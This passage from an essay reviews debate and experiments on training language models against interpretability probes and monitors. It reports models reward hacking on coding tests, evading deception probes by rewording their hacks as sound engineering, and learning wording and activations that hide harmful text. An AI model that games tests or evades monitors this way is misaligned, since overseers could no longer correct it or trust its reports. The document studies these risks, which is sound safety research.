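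Taufeeque and colleagues' *Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) proves that these standard methods put no direct pressure on activations to fool a probe. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* objects that reinforcement learning is designed to find good solutions without such pressure. Even if only one text in 10,000 contained a lie that the probe missed, long training could find and reinforce it. The hallucination experiment scored almost 12 million passages, so an event that rare would have occurred about 1,200 times if its rate had stayed constant.

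A commenter replied that one can rotate a network's activations and adjust its other weights so that it writes exactly the same text. A reward encourages the model to write texts that don't trigger the probe, but not to produce different activations for the same text.

The reward can favour wording that the probe misses, even though it does not act directly on the activations.

The experiments show this kind of evasion. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (July 2026), a review of the evidence, describes how Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on coding tasks in which they could see the test case used to score them. The models could write the expected answer into the code, but they lost reward if a deception probe flagged the attempt. Some learned to present the hack as a sound engineering decision, and others submitted it and then openly admitted it. These texts scored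 low on the probe even when the original model processed them, so the evasion came from the wording.

Larger penalties for triggering the probe and for moving away from the original model's word probabilities made honest solutions much more likely. When both penalties were high enough, the honest models passed all the tests as often as models trained with no incentive to hack. This held for all four models in the study.

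Other experiments had mixed results:

- Gupta and Jenner, whose work the July review also describes, rewarded a model for writing harmful text that a probe missed. About 30% of the evasion remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so the activations had changed as well. This model had no honest way to earn the reward.
- In another experiment in the review, a probe with only about 80% accuracy eliminated reward hacking in every run when its readings lowered the reward. A minority of runs still showed signs of evasion.
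- Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles. A probe identified its correct solutions almost perfectly (AUROC 0.982), but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward.

The evidence supports the critics' objection to sending gradients through a probe, but not a ban on every reward based on model internals. However, the favourable results for such rewards come from tasks where honest solutions were fairly easy to find.

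### Byrnes's open loop

Steven Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models on their internals. He argues in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026) that the danger depends on whether the reward can change the representations that the measure uses.

Byrnes's example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so a belief can apparently trigger a reward signal in the brain. This resembles training on an interpretability measure. Byrnes thinks it can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs to predict the world better and desires in response to rewards. The unpleasant feeling makes a person want the friend to be well, but does not directly erase the belief that triggered it.

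Language models have no such separation, so a reward based on a belief-like representation can also change that representation. Commenters suggested gradient routing, which restricts which weights a training signal can update. The reward would then update only the weights responsible for desires, but it is unclear whether a language model has such weights. A frozen copy of the model provides part of this separation because the reward cannot change the copy's representations.

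Byrnes corrected his argument on 13 February. Suppose a deception probe affects the reward, and the system could follow either of two deceptive plans, only one of which triggers the probe. Learning to predict the world would not create or favour the undetected plan, but if the system happened to try it, reinforcement would make it more common. Reinforcement could also build up to that plan gradually by rewarding partial versions of it. Separating beliefs from desires therefore removes the direct pressure on the representations, but reinforcement can still select plans that escape detection.

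He doesn't consider the arrangement reliable in people either. Some people avoid eye contact because they react to it so strongly, yet they still understand what others feel. Their beliefs about those feelings remain accurate but no longer trigger the reaction.

### Frozen and retrained probes

A developer who trains against a probe can keep the probe fixed or refit it as the model changes. Nanda expects refitting, for example every 100 steps, to make the training more effective but also more dangerous.

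Training can defeat a fixed linear probe just by moving the information away from one direction, and a new probe can then find it elsewhere. If the developer keeps refitting the probe, training can defeat it only by removing the information or storing it in a form that no linear probe can read. Nanda believes that training against a refitted probe optimises against probeability, and could break many other interpretability tools as well.

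One commenter questioned this step, arguing that a model that has already moved a concept from one linear direction to another may do so again, so there is no particular reason to expect it to switch to a non-linear form. Nanda replied that repeated refitting adds much more pressure, but neither had measurements. The results so far give limited support to both views. Wehner and Fritz found that new probes still worked after training against fixed ones. According to the July review, Taufeeque and colleagues found that refitting had little effect on how often models became honest, but this does not show whether refitting would make a model harder to probe after longer training.

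Another commenter noted that developers have long trained language models on something similar to a probe's output, the scores that a reward model gives their answers. Many reward models end in a linear head, which has the same form as a linear probe on the last layer. The commenter saw no sign that training on such scores had seriously harmed interpretability.

The comparison with reward models supports only some uses of probes. A reward model is usually a separate network that stays fixed while the language model trains, like the frozen copy in the hallucination experiment. The comparison therefore gives little support for using probes that read the model being trained, and none for sending gradients through them. Reward models also judge whether an answer is good, whereas critics mainly worry about probes for things a model might hide.

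### Interpretability as a held-out test

Nanda's broadest objection is that all training optimises a proxy for what developers want. Developers routinely train on a model's outputs, although good outputs can also hide bad motives, and he sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently.

A commenter answered that developers who train on behaviour can still examine the model's written reasoning and its internals. But if they train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have improved or may have learned to hide the behaviour, and they have no deeper level to check. Nanda replied that there is more than one way to test internals. Non-linear probes may still work when linear ones fail, as may activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

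Goodfire proposes using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing before release. Training uses its measures constantly, so they must take little compute, while tests before release can be slower and more thorough. For example, the company might train with sparse autoencoders and test with activation oracles. It acknowledges that its solutions are hypothetical, and that tools that rely on the same assumptions about how networks store information may fail together.

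A measure can become less accurate even when it is kept out of training. In *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, researchers at Aether Research trained a model against either a probe or a language model that judged the trained model's text. Training against one sometimes made the other worse at recognising reward hacking. The results are preliminary and come from one model in one coding environment, but they show that a developer has to test whether two measures are independent.

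It is also unclear how much today's interpretability tools are worth protecting. Nanda says he does not know of a lie detector he trusts, and regards the interpretability results in Anthropic's published safety assessments as experimental. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that a deception probe only postpones the work of understanding a model, because someone still has to establish that the probe is valid. Critics of training on internals could reply that weak tools may become essential, so developers should avoid making models harder to read in the meantime.

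Testing also selects among models, even if nobody trains on the test. A commenter on the March post described a company that discards every model its test catches and keeps the first one that passes. If 60% of its models are aligned, 30% are misaligned and caught, and 10% are misaligned and missed, then 10 of every 70 models that pass are misaligned, or about 14%. Training on internals would be better only if it produced undetected misaligned models less than 14% of the time. The post's author objected that a real model may behave well in some situations and badly in others, so it isn't simply aligned or misaligned. Nobody has reliable estimates of these rates.

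### Conditions for using internals

Another suggestion under the March post is to use the measure as a stopping criterion. The developer tracks a reading for reward hacking and halts the run if it rises. The developer then finds and fixes the tasks that the model has learned to cheat on, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the cheating began. Training never rewards the model for a low reading, but the model could still happen to learn a form of cheating that the measure misses. Repeated restarts would also favour such cheating, since the developer only undoes the kinds that the measure detects.

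Some people would allow training on internals once, at the end, after all capability training. They reason that a single round removes the bad behaviour the measure can detect, whereas further capability training would create new behaviour, and another round would then select for whatever the measure misses. They would also run safety evaluations on the model before this final round, and trust the resulting model no more than the earlier one. This prevents the final round from compromising the evaluations, but it cannot reveal problems that the round introduces. The March post instead favours starting near the beginning of training, when the model is less capable and good motives might become established.

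A stricter condition is to train only on measures that capture the deeper structure of a model's reasoning. Hiding a thought from such a measure would also disrupt the reasoning that depends on that thought. A linear probe does not meet this condition, because it can detect information that the model never uses.

The July review would let developers train on any measure as long as they keep others that are not correlated with it. It takes this rule from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who wants developers to have at least one test and never train on it or anything similar. The rule is sensible, but the Aether results show that it is hard to know in advance which measures are similar.

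### What developers say they do

OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid grading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, during reinforcement learning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains this policy and reports that the company had sometimes broken it by accident. OpenAI found little cause for concern in these incidents, but expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would make it less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with this analysis.

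This policy is not evidence about circuits or probes, because written reasoning may leave out what determined the answer, whereas researchers can test a proposed circuit by intervening on the activations. The July review adds that if training moves a bad plan from the written reasoning into the activations, no text monitor can find it, but a developer can still fit new probes at other layers. People can also read written reasoning directly, so training on it damages evidence they already use. The review therefore considers it safer to train on probes than on monitors of written reasoning.

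Goodfire openly trains on internals, but it argues in an essay that such methods need extensive testing before anyone uses them near a frontier model. In July 2026, it announced a private test version of Silico, a training platform on which it had reproduced the hallucination method. Some critics object mainly that Goodfire might sell such methods to the largest developers. Nanda doubts that Goodfire plans to do this. He would also be surprised if developers used internals in frontier training soon, because that would complicate an already delicate system. A commenter estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days at most.

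### The factual questions that divide the sides

Several of these disagreements depend on facts that experiments could establish:

- How often is evasion easier than honesty on hard tasks? Most of the encouraging results come from tasks where the model could find an honest solution without much difficulty.
- Does reinforcement learning find rare evasions when it runs for much longer? Critics expect that it will, and the existing experiments are short compared with the training of frontier models.
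- After training against a fixed probe, can researchers still fit a new one, and does repeated refitting eventually make this impossible?
- When a probe fails, do activation oracles and other more expressive tools fail with it?
- Can any internal measure reliably detect deception in a model that nobody has trained on internals? If none can, such training has less to destroy, but developers also have less reason to trust the measure as a target.
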